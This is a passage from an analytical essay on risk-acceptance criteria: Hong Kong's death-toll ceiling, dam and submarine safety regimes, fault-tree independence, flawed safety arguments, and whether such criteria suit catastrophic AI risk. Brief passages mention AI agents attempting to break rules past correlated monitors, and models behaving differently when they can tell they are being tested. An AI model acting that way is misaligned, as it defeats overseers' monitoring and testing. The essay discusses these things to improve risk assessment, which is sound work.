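The Hong Kong government treats a possible 2,000 deaths as close to forbidden at a gas store and as a reason for closer examination below a hillside. Its ceiling of 1,000 is therefore a judgement about installations that planners can move, shrink or refuse, not a general judgement of how many deaths are too many. Applying the same ceiling to AI requires a separate argument.

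The hillside graph is only partly an example of the third view, however. Inside the band, the upper line continues at a slope of −1, as supporters of the extended line would draw it. At 5,000 deaths it turns vertical, as supporters of prohibition would want. The government left only a fivefold range of death tolls to judgement, whereas eight billion deaths is 1.6 million times as many as 5,000. The precedent supports the third view mainly because officials faced with a new hazard did not assume that the old limit applied. They commissioned a study, consulted engineers and set a new one.

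The precedent does not favour leniency towards AI either. The hillsides were there before the city, whereas a company chooses to build an AI system, much as an operator chooses to build a gas store. A government can refuse a system it has not yet allowed. Models that developers have already published are more like the hillsides, because a government can only try to limit the damage.

### What the graph takes for granted

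Supporters of the third view can also argue that the largest AI scenarios would not meet the conditions the graph depends on, which are a single site, a population with a boundary, and a government that survives the accident.

For landslides, the site is a 500-metre strip along the foot of a slope. The 1998 study uses this length so that the number of people exposed is similar to the number near an industrial plant. The length affects whether the landslide risk reaches the upper line. Suppose 20 neighbouring strips each have a 1 in 20 million chance per year of a landslide that kills 1,000 people. Each strip's frequency is a twentieth of the upper line's value for 1,000 deaths. If an assessor treats all ten kilometres as one site, the combined frequency is 1 in a million per year, which is exactly on the line, although no slope has become more dangerous.

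AI has no agreed equivalent of the strip. The "site" could be one model, everything one company runs, or the whole industry. If 20 companies each run five models with the same independent risk, the industry's accident frequency is 100 times that of one model. The graph can't show which frequency to compare with the line, because that choice was made for hillsides before the graph was drawn.

The population also needs a boundary, so that assessors know whom to count and officials know who is responsible. Porter and Morgenstern observe that the usual definition of the zone around a slope works where a single authority approves development, "but otherwise has its limitations". They propose a wider zone that can cross jurisdictions and include several landslides. A zone drawn this way for an AI system that could start a pandemic would cover the world, and no single authority approves development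 worldwide.

The last condition is that institutions survive the accident and learn from it. After a landslide, the government can investigate, change its rules and correct a criterion that turns out to be too lax. Its plan to finalise the hillside criteria after a period of trial use relies on being able to make such corrections. If a limit on the risk of human extinction failed, nobody would be left to correct it.

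A 2006 review of landslide assessment, published by Hong Kong's Civil Engineering and Development Department, gives a related warning about simpler schemes that score slopes. Engineers usually check such a scheme against known results over a certain range, and outside that range it "could even give misleading results". Criterion lines express what a society will accept and do not predict which slopes will fail. But people also decide what they will accept by considering particular cases, so a line drawn for chlorine stores may be similarly misleading when applied to a billion deaths.

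This argument excludes only AI accidents that don't meet at least one of the criterion's conditions, such as a pandemic or a permanent loss of control. If an AI system controls a chlorine store and releases the gas, the existing criterion applies whatever caused the leak, because the accident has a site, a bounded population and a government that survives it.

This view does not refute the extended line either. Supporters of the extended line can concede that a Hong Kong planning committee has no authority over human extinction, and defend a slope of −1 as a moral claim instead. They would then have to choose the constant C themselves, because they could not take it from regulators.

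### The objection that the worst losses get the least guidance

Under the third view, an operator whose store could kill 50 people has to meet a numerical limit, but a company whose product could kill 50 million only has to persuade officials. The company usually knows more about the product than they do, and it can offer jobs, tax revenue or a military advantage. The people at risk are spread across the world, and some have not been born. Each permission also makes the next harder to refuse, and the risks from separate permissions can add up to a large total, as in the ruin argument.

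This can happen even in a careful system. More than 25 years after the study named the intense scrutiny region, the guidance still does not specify what the scrutiny consists of. The fuel depot at Tuen Mun is another warning, since the officials' mistake came to light only because a neighbouring company could afford to go to court.

Supporters of the third view reply that a decision can be strict without a permitted frequency. The fuel depot case supports them too, because the Airport Authority lost its permit for failing to calculate a risk, not for exceeding a limit. A court can enforce a duty to calculate risk even if nobody has decided what level of risk is acceptable. In a 2002 report on slopes, the Civil Engineering and Development Department described comparing calculated risk with criteria as "not necessarily the most important part" of a decision.

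The Geotechnical Engineering Office already refuses some sites without relying on a risk figure. Ho and Roberts explain that it objects in principle to new homes too close to high, steep ground. If the ground rises 50 metres above the site, "too close" means within about 71 metres horizontally, and the distance grows with the height. The office also objects to sites on or just below ground with active, large-scale movement. A developer cannot overcome the objection by calculating that a landslide is unlikely.

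This is good evidence that a rule can be firm without using a probability, but it does not show that such a rule would be easy to write for AI. Anyone with a map can measure a slope's height and distance, and Hong Kong can check its rules against records of about 110,000 past landslides. No comparable measurement or record exists for AI systems that could kill millions.

### What a separate decision would need

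A government that adopted the third view would first have to specify which activities need the separate decision. The trigger could be a credible way for an activity to kill more than a stated number of people. The government would still have to set a number, but it would be a number of deaths rather than of years between accidents. Someone other than the applicant has to judge whether the activity meets the trigger, since with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, a company that expects 1,100 has an incentive to report 900. The activity should not go ahead until that judgment is made, because otherwise a company could gain by delaying it.

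The decision also needs a named person or body with authority over everyone who might do the same thing. A partial precedent is *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963), in which President Kennedy approved instructions on large-scale experiments that might harm the environment. It went to eleven officials, including the heads of the space and atomic energy agencies. This brought the matter to the highest level of government instead of leaving it to the agency that wanted the experiment. But a national decision-maker, who can refuse permission at home, cannot consent for people in other countries, so permission for anything that endangers them would also need the agreement of their governments.

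The applicant should have to prove specific claims, because a general demand to prove that an activity is safe may be impossible to meet or may produce only a confident assurance. The applicant could be required to list the ways the activity might exceed the trigger, including those it considers incredible, and give evidence for dismissing each one. It could also be required to show what benefit people would lose without the activity and why a safer method would not provide most of it. Independent experts would then need enough access, money and time to test these claims. If they could not resolve a serious doubt, the application would be refused.

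The decision-maker would also have to keep a running list of permissions and consider their combined risk. Each permission should lapse after a fixed period or when the activity changes substantially, so that approval of one AI model does not cover a more capable successor.

The public record serves much of the purpose of a numerical limit. It should contain the evidence, the dissenting opinions and the highest risk that the evidence does not rule out, expressed in expected deaths. An official who approves an activity because its risk of causing extinction is at most 1 in a million is accepting up to 8,000 expected deaths, and should have to write that down. Over time, these entries would show what limit officials were applying in practice, and people could object to it.

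For most public decisions, officials need only publish their reasons afterwards, because voters can remove an official who chose badly and courts can award damages. Neither remedy would exist after a loss that destroyed the courts and the voters. If a decision risked such a loss, officials would have to publish their reasons before it took effect, early enough for a court or legislature to stop it.

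## Whether such low frequencies can be shown

Very low frequencies are hard to demonstrate, and this is a bigger problem for some of the three views than for others. Under Hong Kong's ceiling, an operator whose store could kill more than 1,000 people must show that such an accident is rarer than 1 in a billion per year. If nobody can show this, the ceiling becomes a prohibition in practice, even though the city's officials say it does not mean "never". Hong Kong's line, extended to an accident that kills eight billion people, permits a frequency of only about 1 in 8 trillion per year, and Kent's target is lower still. The problem is smaller for the third view, because an official who follows it can treat an uncertain estimate as one piece of evidence among several.

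Operating experience alone can't show that accidents are this rare, so the figure has to come from a calculation. If an accident has not happened in n years of operation, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its frequency is below about 3/n per year. Showing that the frequency is below 1 in a billion per year would take three billion years without an accident, or 300,000 years at each of 10,000 identical plants.

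### How a calculation gets to one in a billion

Engineers often use a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works backwards to the smaller failures that could cause it, alone or together. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all happen to cause the accident, and adds the probabilities of failures that could each cause it alone. The first large-scale use of the method was a 1975 study of reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

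Take a gas tank whose level control fails during filling about once in ten years. Three safeguards then have to fail before a large cloud of gas escapes. The operator misses the alarm 1 time in 100, an automatic valve fails to close 1 time in 1,000, and an emergency stop on the pumps fails 1 time in 1,000. The frequency of the accident is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001 per year

or 1 in a billion. Nobody needs to have seen the accident, because a crew can test a valve several thousand times and count the failures. This is the main strength of the method.

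The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that one crew services all three, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the crew has left all of them switched off. This lapse is ten times less likely than a failure of the automatic valve alone, but the frequency is now

0.1 × (0.0001 + 0.00000001) ≈ 0.00001 per year

or 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original figure.

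| Chance that one lapse disables all three safeguards | Frequency of the accident | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 billion per year | – |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500 million per year | 2 times |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10 million per year | about 100 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 per year | about 10,000 times |

A fourth safeguard doesn't help if the same lapse disables it. If a different crew maintains it and it fails 1 time in 1,000, the frequency falls to about 1 in 100 million, which is still ten times Hong Kong's floor.

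Analysts make an allowance for shared faults. But to keep the result near 1 in a billion, the allowance in this example would have to be about 1 in 100 million, and no crew has serviced enough tanks to support a number that low. The closed valves at Three Mile Island were a real case of a shared fault.

The calculation also covers only the accidents the analyst has listed. An accident that nobody foresaw, like some of the past tank failures in the fuel depot case, adds nothing to the result.

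### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A more general version of the problem comes from three researchers at Oxford, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is then

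P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. The report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose the argument looks very solid and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that, even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

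or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term.

This result depends equally on the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and on the other assumption, which is much harder to estimate.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
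| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

To gauge the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look at how often experts make mistakes. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. These are loose comparisons, since many retractions are for misconduct and a safety report gets more checking than a drug chart. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is a closer comparison, because its designers were leading physicists working on something they knew to be dangerous. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

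The argument that put the risk from the Brookhaven collider below 2 in a billion per year had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The episode is good evidence that expert safety arguments contain flaws, but a flaw in the argument need not mean that the danger is greater.

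Once a claimed probability is small enough, making it smaller has practically no effect on the overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is wrong, 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻¹² give practically the same overall risk, for any plausible probability of an accident when the reasoning is wrong.

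The chance that a safety argument is flawed is a serious difficulty for the extended line. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, an activity could meet the limit of 1 in 8 trillion per year only if the yearly chance of extinction were below 1 in 8 billion even when the argument was wrong. An applicant would need a second argument to show that, and it could also be flawed.

### Replies to the argument

When a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, doubt about its argument raises the average estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that the true risk could just as well be lower than reported, but only for ordinary probabilities. This reasoning about very low estimates seems right, though it doesn't establish how far to raise them.

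Several independent arguments leave less room for error than one. This is one answer to the objection that no evidence could ever be good enough because every argument might be flawed. Physicists used three arguments to show that the Large Hadron Collider would not create a dangerous black hole. First, several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it did not evaporate, it could be more dangerous than those made by cosmic rays only if it lost its electric charge quickly, which physicists do not expect. Third, even if it did lose its charge quickly, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

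If each of three arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion. But the flaws may not be independent, as with the safeguards in the gas tank calculation. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the three arguments share a mistaken assumption, that chance alone is 10,000 times as large as 1 in a billion.

Some critics think the argument would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar objection, Pascal's mugging, in which someone can justify any demand by claiming that a large enough disaster will otherwise follow. It considers the objection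 irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance that they are right raises an estimate of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

The strongest practical reply concerns the second term. Even a badly designed fuel tank rarely bursts. In the fuel depot case, the published failure rates ran from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 per tank per year. If an operator claims 1 in a billion for one tank and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the accident record can supply the probability of failure if it is flawed. The overall figure is then between 1.2 and 11 in a billion per year. That misses Hong Kong's floor, but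 not by much, and a somewhat better design could meet it at the low end of the range. A long record of similar equipment limits how likely failure could be if the argument is wrong, but experiments and technologies without such a record have no comparable limit.

### A dam criterion that stops falling

Australian engineers dealt with the problem by no longer requiring very low frequencies. In 1994 the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) adopted a criterion line that became steeper as the death toll rose. Four years later, its working group proposed a line that has a slope of −1 until the permitted frequency falls to 1 in a million per year, and is horizontal from there on (ANCOLD 1998). A stricter line, the objective for new dams and major enlargements, becomes horizontal at 1 in 10 million per year.

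The working group reasoned that either builders could not make dams safer than this at a practicable cost, given the uncertainties about materials and ground conditions, or, if they could, nobody could reliably assess such low probabilities. Historically, about 1 dam in 10,000 had failed each year, so the limit already required a failure rate a hundred times lower than average. The group found it hardly credible that existing methods of design and construction could reliably achieve an even lower rate. It also saw little point in keeping the steeper slope, which would have made only a small difference above the cut-off.

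Oddly, a criterion with this cut-off requires no extra safety for more deaths above a certain size of accident. Suppose the limit on yearly frequency is 0.001/N, where N is the number of deaths, until it reaches 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths and stays there. A dam that would kill 1,000 people and one that would kill 100,000 are then both allowed to fail once in a million years, although expected deaths are 0.001 a year for the first and 0.1 for the second. Without the cut-off, the second dam would have to be a hundred times safer than the first.

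The ALARP duty, which applies between the limit and the objective, softens this, because a measure that protects 100,000 people justifies more spending than one that protects 1,000. The result is also easier to understand for existing dams. ANCOLD expected bringing all of them below the cut-off to be unrealistically expensive, and emptying a reservoir also has drawbacks.

At high death tolls, Hong Kong's limit becomes stricter and Australia's more lenient. An installation in Hong Kong that could kill 2,000 people with a frequency of 1 in 2 million per year exceeds the limit by a factor of 500, while a dam with the same risk passes under the 1998 Australian limit. A regulator who doubts that anyone can show a frequency below 1 in a million could reasonably refuse every new dam above a city. ANCOLD had the same doubt but stopped asking for proof. This choice determines whether the dam's owner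 or the people downstream bear the consequences of the uncertainty. ANCOLD has since changed its guidance, publishing full guidelines in 2003 and later a new edition.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees many hydroelectric dams, treats the same corner of the graph differently. Under its guidelines (FERC 2020), a dam whose failure could kill 1,000 people or more, with an estimated frequency below 1 in a million per year, neither passes nor fails automatically. The commission decides each case on its merits, considering how much confidence the estimate deserves, whether the analysis of possible failures was adequate, whether the dam meets its engineering standards and what benefits it provides. This is close to the third view, and more specific than Hong Kong's "intense scrutiny" of hillsides because it lists what reviewers must check.

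### Submarines certified on records

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme avoids having to show a low accident frequency by certifying something else. It began in 1963 after the submarine Thresher sank, killing all 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress what investigators believed had happened (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. At its last overhaul, workers tested 145 of them and found 14 per cent below standard, which suggests that more than 400 were below standard in all. One or more joints probably failed and flooded the engine room. The water shut down the reactor, and ice seems to have blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

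The Navy now certifies a submarine on "objective quality evidence", which consists of records such as weld forms, pressure tests and material checks, each signed by the person who did the work. Independent reviewers examine these records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the vessel. According to Sullivan, the Navy cannot certify work that lacks them, however skilled the workers were.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the 40 years after that it lost only Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and training may explain part of the improvement. The record also provides little evidence about very low frequencies. If 100 certified submarines had been in service throughout those 40 years, 4,000 submarine-years without a loss would show only that the rate was probably below 1 in 1,300 per submarine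 per year.

SUBSAFE establishes that a submarine meets its requirements, which inspectors can check, but not that those requirements are sufficient. The requirements came from a disaster investigation, and the Navy changed them 37 times in the first 11 years. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat requirements as goals. A programme like this depends on surviving its early mistakes, so it is a poor model for a hazard whose first accident could leave no chance to correct the requirements.

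### How precisely anyone can estimate AI risk

AI risk estimates are much less precise than the figures for tanks or dams. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on how best to model AI risk. Fault trees work for reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails. A general-purpose AI system has no fixed set of tasks, its errors can look like correct output, and nobody can fully trace how it reaches a decision.

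Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that public attempts to estimate the risk mostly measured what models can do, such as how well they answer questions about dangerous biology. They regard a capability score as only one input to a risk estimate. The score leaves out who would misuse the model, what else they would need and how many people they could harm.

Newer methods are meant to fill these gaps. One adapts nuclear risk assessment to AI and, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, sorts risks into broad bands instead of giving single probabilities. Another breaks a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps and estimates each one. A third uses Bayesian networks, in which the probability of a later step can depend on the earlier ones and analysts can update the result as evidence comes in. Work on catastrophic scenarios is still mostly qualitative, and there are few ways to assign probabilities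 to them.

An example shows how imprecise an estimate of such a frequency could be. Suppose someone attempts a catastrophic attack with AI once a year and has to complete five steps. Experts put the chance of success at each step between 1 and 10 per cent, which would be a fairly narrow range for this subject. If the steps are independent, the frequency of a successful attack is between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100,000 per year. The low end is ten times below Hong Kong's floor, and the high end is ten thousand times above it. The frequency could be higher still if success at the first step makes success at the others more likely. If each step has a 10 per cent chance overall, but an attacker who completes the first has a 50 per cent chance at each of the others, the frequency is 1 in 160 per year.

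Direct estimates from experts vary widely too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Other researchers think this highly unlikely. Estimates vary widely even for hazards with decades of data. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite an estimate that the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001 and 7 per cent, a 7,000-fold range. They warn against using such a wide range as a reason to ignore the risk, since its high upper end should make people take the risk more seriously. They also point out that a probability produced to draw attention to a danger may be unsuitable for deciding how to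 manage it.

Spread evenly over a century, the survey's lower median answer of 5 per cent is 1 in 2,000 per year, which is 500,000 times Hong Kong's floor. To meet the floor, the chance over the whole century would have to be below 1 in 10 million. Even a sceptic's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would still be a hundred times that limit.

Imprecise estimates can settle some decisions. If every credible estimate for an activity lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million per year, the activity exceeds a limit of 1 in a billion wherever in that range the true frequency lies. Rough evidence can be enough to refuse an activity under the extended line, but not to approve one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that decision-makers always have to work with contested probabilities when doing nothing is simply one of their options. Under a very low limit, however, a developer seeking permission has a much heavier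 burden of proof than a critic opposing it.

### Evidence that would narrow the gap

Developers could test their safeguards together instead of one at a time. Suppose two automated monitors each miss 1 in 100 attempts by an AI agent to break its rules. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same attempt 1 time in 10,000. But monitors built on similar models may tend to miss the same attempts, and a trial with 10,000 attempts might show that both miss 1 in 200. This would reveal the shared fault that the gas tank calculation left out, at least for the kinds of attempt that testers thought to include.

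Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk model against smaller and more common accidents. A model that predicts how often AI will help someone cause a catastrophe should also predict how often AI will help with ordinary fraud or minor cyberattacks. If it predicts 20 serious intrusions in a year and investigators count 200, its estimate for catastrophes deserves little trust. Accurate predictions of small incidents make that estimate more believable, although a catastrophe may involve mechanisms that small incidents do not. This check requires companies to report incidents consistently. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that it is higher, and having outsiders repeat the calculations.

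Touzet and colleagues call for research that connects laboratory tests with harm in the real world. Without it, no one could convert even a perfect test score into a number of deaths per year. This research could produce defensible estimates for particular steps in a scenario, such as how much a model improves a novice's chance of completing a laboratory procedure.

Three million independent trials without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in a million tasks, but a service that handles a billion tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The result would apply only to tasks like those tested, and only if the model behaved the same way when it could tell it was being tested. Better testing could make estimates of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million credible for well-defined failures. Very few kinds of evidence could support an estimate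 of 1 in a billion per year for a catastrophe, and the most convincing is a physical limit on what the system can affect.

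## What a ceiling does to choices between options

Even if every estimated frequency were correct, a ceiling could lead a regulator to approve the more dangerous of two designs. Suppose a company wants to build a gas storage facility in Hong Kong and has two designs, each with one possible serious accident.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the accident | 900 | 1,100 |
| Frequency | 1 in 1 million per year | 1 in 500 million per year |
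| Highest frequency Hong Kong permits | 1 in 900,000 per year | 1 in 1 billion per year |
| Result | ALARP region | Unacceptable |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0009 | 0.0000022 |

Design A has about 400 times the expected deaths of design B, but the guideline permits A and forbids B. Without the ceiling, B would fall below the lower sloping line and need no further safety measures.

The ceiling can also conflict with the ALARP duty, which applies to design A. Replacing A with B would remove nearly all of the 0.0009 expected deaths a year. At the British figures used earlier, the duty would require the owner to make the change if it cost less than about £15,000 a year, but the ceiling forbids the change even if it costs nothing.

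The ceiling gives an owner who starts with design B a bad incentive. A smaller tank would bring the death toll down to 900, but it would need more frequent deliveries, and most of the danger may come from filling it. The owner could pass the test by switching to the smaller tank, even if that made the accident 500 times more frequent.

### The case for refusing design B

One defence of the ceiling is that B looks safer only because its estimated frequency is very low. If the true frequency is more than about 400 times the estimate, B has more expected deaths than A. Errors that large are possible. In the gas tank calculation, a single maintenance lapse raised the frequency by a factor of 10,000.

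But the estimate for A may be wrong too. Suppose each safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a store with a flawed argument has its accident with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year. The overall frequency is then about 2 in a million per year for A and 1 in a million for B, which gives 0.0018 and 0.0011 expected deaths per year. The doubt removes most of B's advantage, but A is still worse. Refusing B is justified only if its estimate is less reliable than A's. That may well be true if B's estimate depends on several safeguards and A's on a long record of similar tanks, but a regulator could check this instead of assuming it.

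Another defence is that a large disaster can overwhelm rescue services, hospitals and the government itself, so people die of treatable injuries and nobody restores order. But to justify choosing A, an accident with 1,100 deaths would have to be more than 500 times as bad as one with 900. It is hard to believe that 200 more deaths make that much difference. If hospitals would fail, analysts can add the resulting deaths to the toll. The defence works much better for a loss that leaves no functioning government anywhere, because no number of extra deaths can represent losing the ability to recover.

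A ceiling also has a practical defence. *Societal risk criteria*, by the consultancy TÜV Rheinland, notes that a steep criterion line favours designs with less potential for large accidents, and a ceiling does this even more strongly. A company that cannot build B may look for a remote site or store less gas, and the result may be better than either design. But the company has no reason to look if it can build A. TÜV Rheinland also warns that criteria that are too severe lose their usefulness.

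### Losses above the ceiling look alike

A regulator sometimes has to compare options that all fail. Evans and Høj describe a score for this purpose. With F(n) as the frequency of accidents that kill n or more people and C(n) as the criterion line, the score is

v = the largest value of F(n) / C(n) at any n

A system's score is the factor by which the regulator would have to multiply the whole line to make the system just tolerable. A system that touches the line scores 1, and the rule is to choose the option with the lowest score. Design A scores 0.9 and design B scores 2.

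If a ceiling means that no frequency is acceptable for a larger toll, C(n) is zero for every n above the ceiling, and dividing by C(n) makes the score infinite. A store that could kill 2,000 people and a technology that could kill everyone then both score infinity, however rare the accidents are. Hong Kong's limit of 1 in a billion per year keeps the score finite. But if a regulator applied that limit to every larger toll, the scores could rank options in the wrong order.

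| | 2,000 deaths, 5 in a billion per year | Eight billion deaths, 2 in a billion per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.00001 | 16 |
| Score if nothing is permitted above the ceiling | Infinite | Infinite |
| Score with a flat limit of 1 in a billion | 5 | 2 |
| Score on the extended line, 0.001/N | 0.01 | 16,000 |

With the flat limit, the option that risks human extinction gets the lowest score, although it has 1.6 million times the expected deaths. The score reflects how often deaths exceed the ceiling but not by how much.

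Duties that outweigh everything else raise a similar problem. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 1 in 5, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million. If a death counts as infinitely bad, a rule based on expected harm permits the doctor to choose any of the three, just as the ruin argument gives no reason to prefer a smaller chance of extinction.

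Smith avoids this by giving outcomes several separate values instead of one total. The doctor can then compare the drugs by the chance of death first, and choose the third medicine. A regulator could do the same with several ceilings, comparing options first by the chance of extinction, then by the chance of millions of deaths, then by the chance of thousands.

This ranks the options, but the first comparison nearly always decides the ranking. Suppose one policy is certain to kill a million people and has a 10 in a trillion chance of causing extinction. Another kills nobody and has an 11 in a trillion chance. The regulator would have to choose the first policy, even though its lower extinction risk avoids only 0.008 expected deaths.

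### What a floor or more ceilings would repair

A floor solves the problem with the two policies. If the regulator ignores any chance of extinction below 1 in a billion, the policies tie on extinction and the regulator chooses between them based on the million deaths. Lawyers call such a threshold a de minimis criterion, and *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) describes these criteria as widespread in American risk regulation. But a floor only excludes extinction risks below it, and doesn't rank the risks above it by death toll.

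Smith also uses a floor, but warns that it can make the theory unstable. He proposes defining a negligible risk by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable. For a regulator, this would be uncomfortably close to the old credibility test that the court rejected in the fuel depot case.

A criterion can also have several ceilings, each with a lower permitted frequency than the one before. For example, the limit could be 1 in a billion per year above 1,000 deaths, 1 in a trillion above a million, and 1 in a thousand trillion for extinction. In the table above, the accident with 2,000 deaths would still score 5, but the extinction risk would score 2 million.

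The staircase separates thousands of deaths from millions, and millions from extinction. Within a step, it doesn't distinguish between death tolls any more than a single ceiling does, so 2 million deaths and 2 billion get the same score at the same frequency. The problem with designs A and B also recurs at each boundary between steps. An accident with 900,000 deaths would pass at 1 in a billion per year, while one with 1.1 million deaths would fail at 2 in a trillion, although the first again has about 400 times the expected deaths.

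Adding more steps makes these jumps smaller. If there is a step at every tenfold rise in deaths, and each step lowers the limit tenfold, no jump is larger than a factor of ten. With a step at every death toll, the staircase becomes a sloping line, so a regulator who keeps adding steps to fix a ceiling ends up with the extended line.

*Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2005) contains a proof which suggests that a compromise is hard to find. The proof starts with a consistent ranking in which a chance of a small gain can make up for a risk of a small loss. It shows that, under certain assumptions, a chance of a small gain can then also make up for a risk of a huge loss. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz add that it is difficult to say what follows from this.

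Doubling a toll of 1,000 deaths 23 times gives more than eight billion, which would mean extinction. If a large enough fall in probability can make up for each doubling, then some chance of extinction is no worse than the original chance of 1,000 deaths. A supporter of a ceiling therefore has to name a doubling that no fall in probability can make up for. The step from 1,000 deaths to 2,000 is a weak candidate, and the last doubling is a better one because it removes the survivors who could rebuild.

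### When every option could exceed the ceiling

The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a rule that works like a ceiling. It excludes an option if there is any chance that its outcome will be worse than a fixed level, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The rule does not determine which of the remaining options to choose, and sometimes it excludes them all.

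Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow a powerful AI system that would speed up vaccine research. Without it, there is a 1 in 200 chance over the next century of a pandemic that kills a billion people. With it, that chance falls to 1 in 500, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system itself causes the death of all eight billion.

| Over the next century | Refuse the system | Allow the system |
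|---|---|---|
| Chance of the pandemic | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the AI system kills everyone | 0 | 0.1% |
| Chance of a loss above the ceiling | 0.5% | about 0.3% |
| Expected deaths | 5 million | 10 million |

Peterson's rule removes both options. A government that minimises the chance of exceeding the ceiling would allow the system, while one that minimises expected deaths would refuse it. The answers differ because a billion deaths and eight billion count as the same failure under the ceiling. Allowing the system would lead to fewer expected deaths only if its chance of killing everyone were below about 1 in 2,700.

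**Prohibition.** The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that strong precautionary rules are paralysing, because both regulating and not regulating carry some risk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that most such rules apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This is a fair answer for a gas store, because rejecting the store does not risk a catastrophe, but it does not help in the example, where both dangers are severe.

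A supporter of prohibition can reply that the ban covers only catastrophes that people cause, not those they fail to prevent. Some philosophers hold that a government's duty not to harm its people is stronger than its duty to benefit them. On this view, the government must refuse the AI system even if refusal leaves people more exposed to a pandemic. The distinction gives a definite answer, but the greater the danger the system would have prevented, the more harm refusal allows. If a pandemic would almost certainly kill everyone without the system, few people would still want the government to refuse it.

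Stephen Gardiner's version of precaution avoids such cases by restricting the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He applies the rule only if reliable probabilities are unavailable, the threats are realistic, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees. In the example, maximin would favour refusing the system, because a billion deaths are less bad than eight billion. But the worst outcome of refusal is also unacceptable, so refusal doesn't guarantee a tolerable minimum, and Gardiner's argument for the rule fails here.

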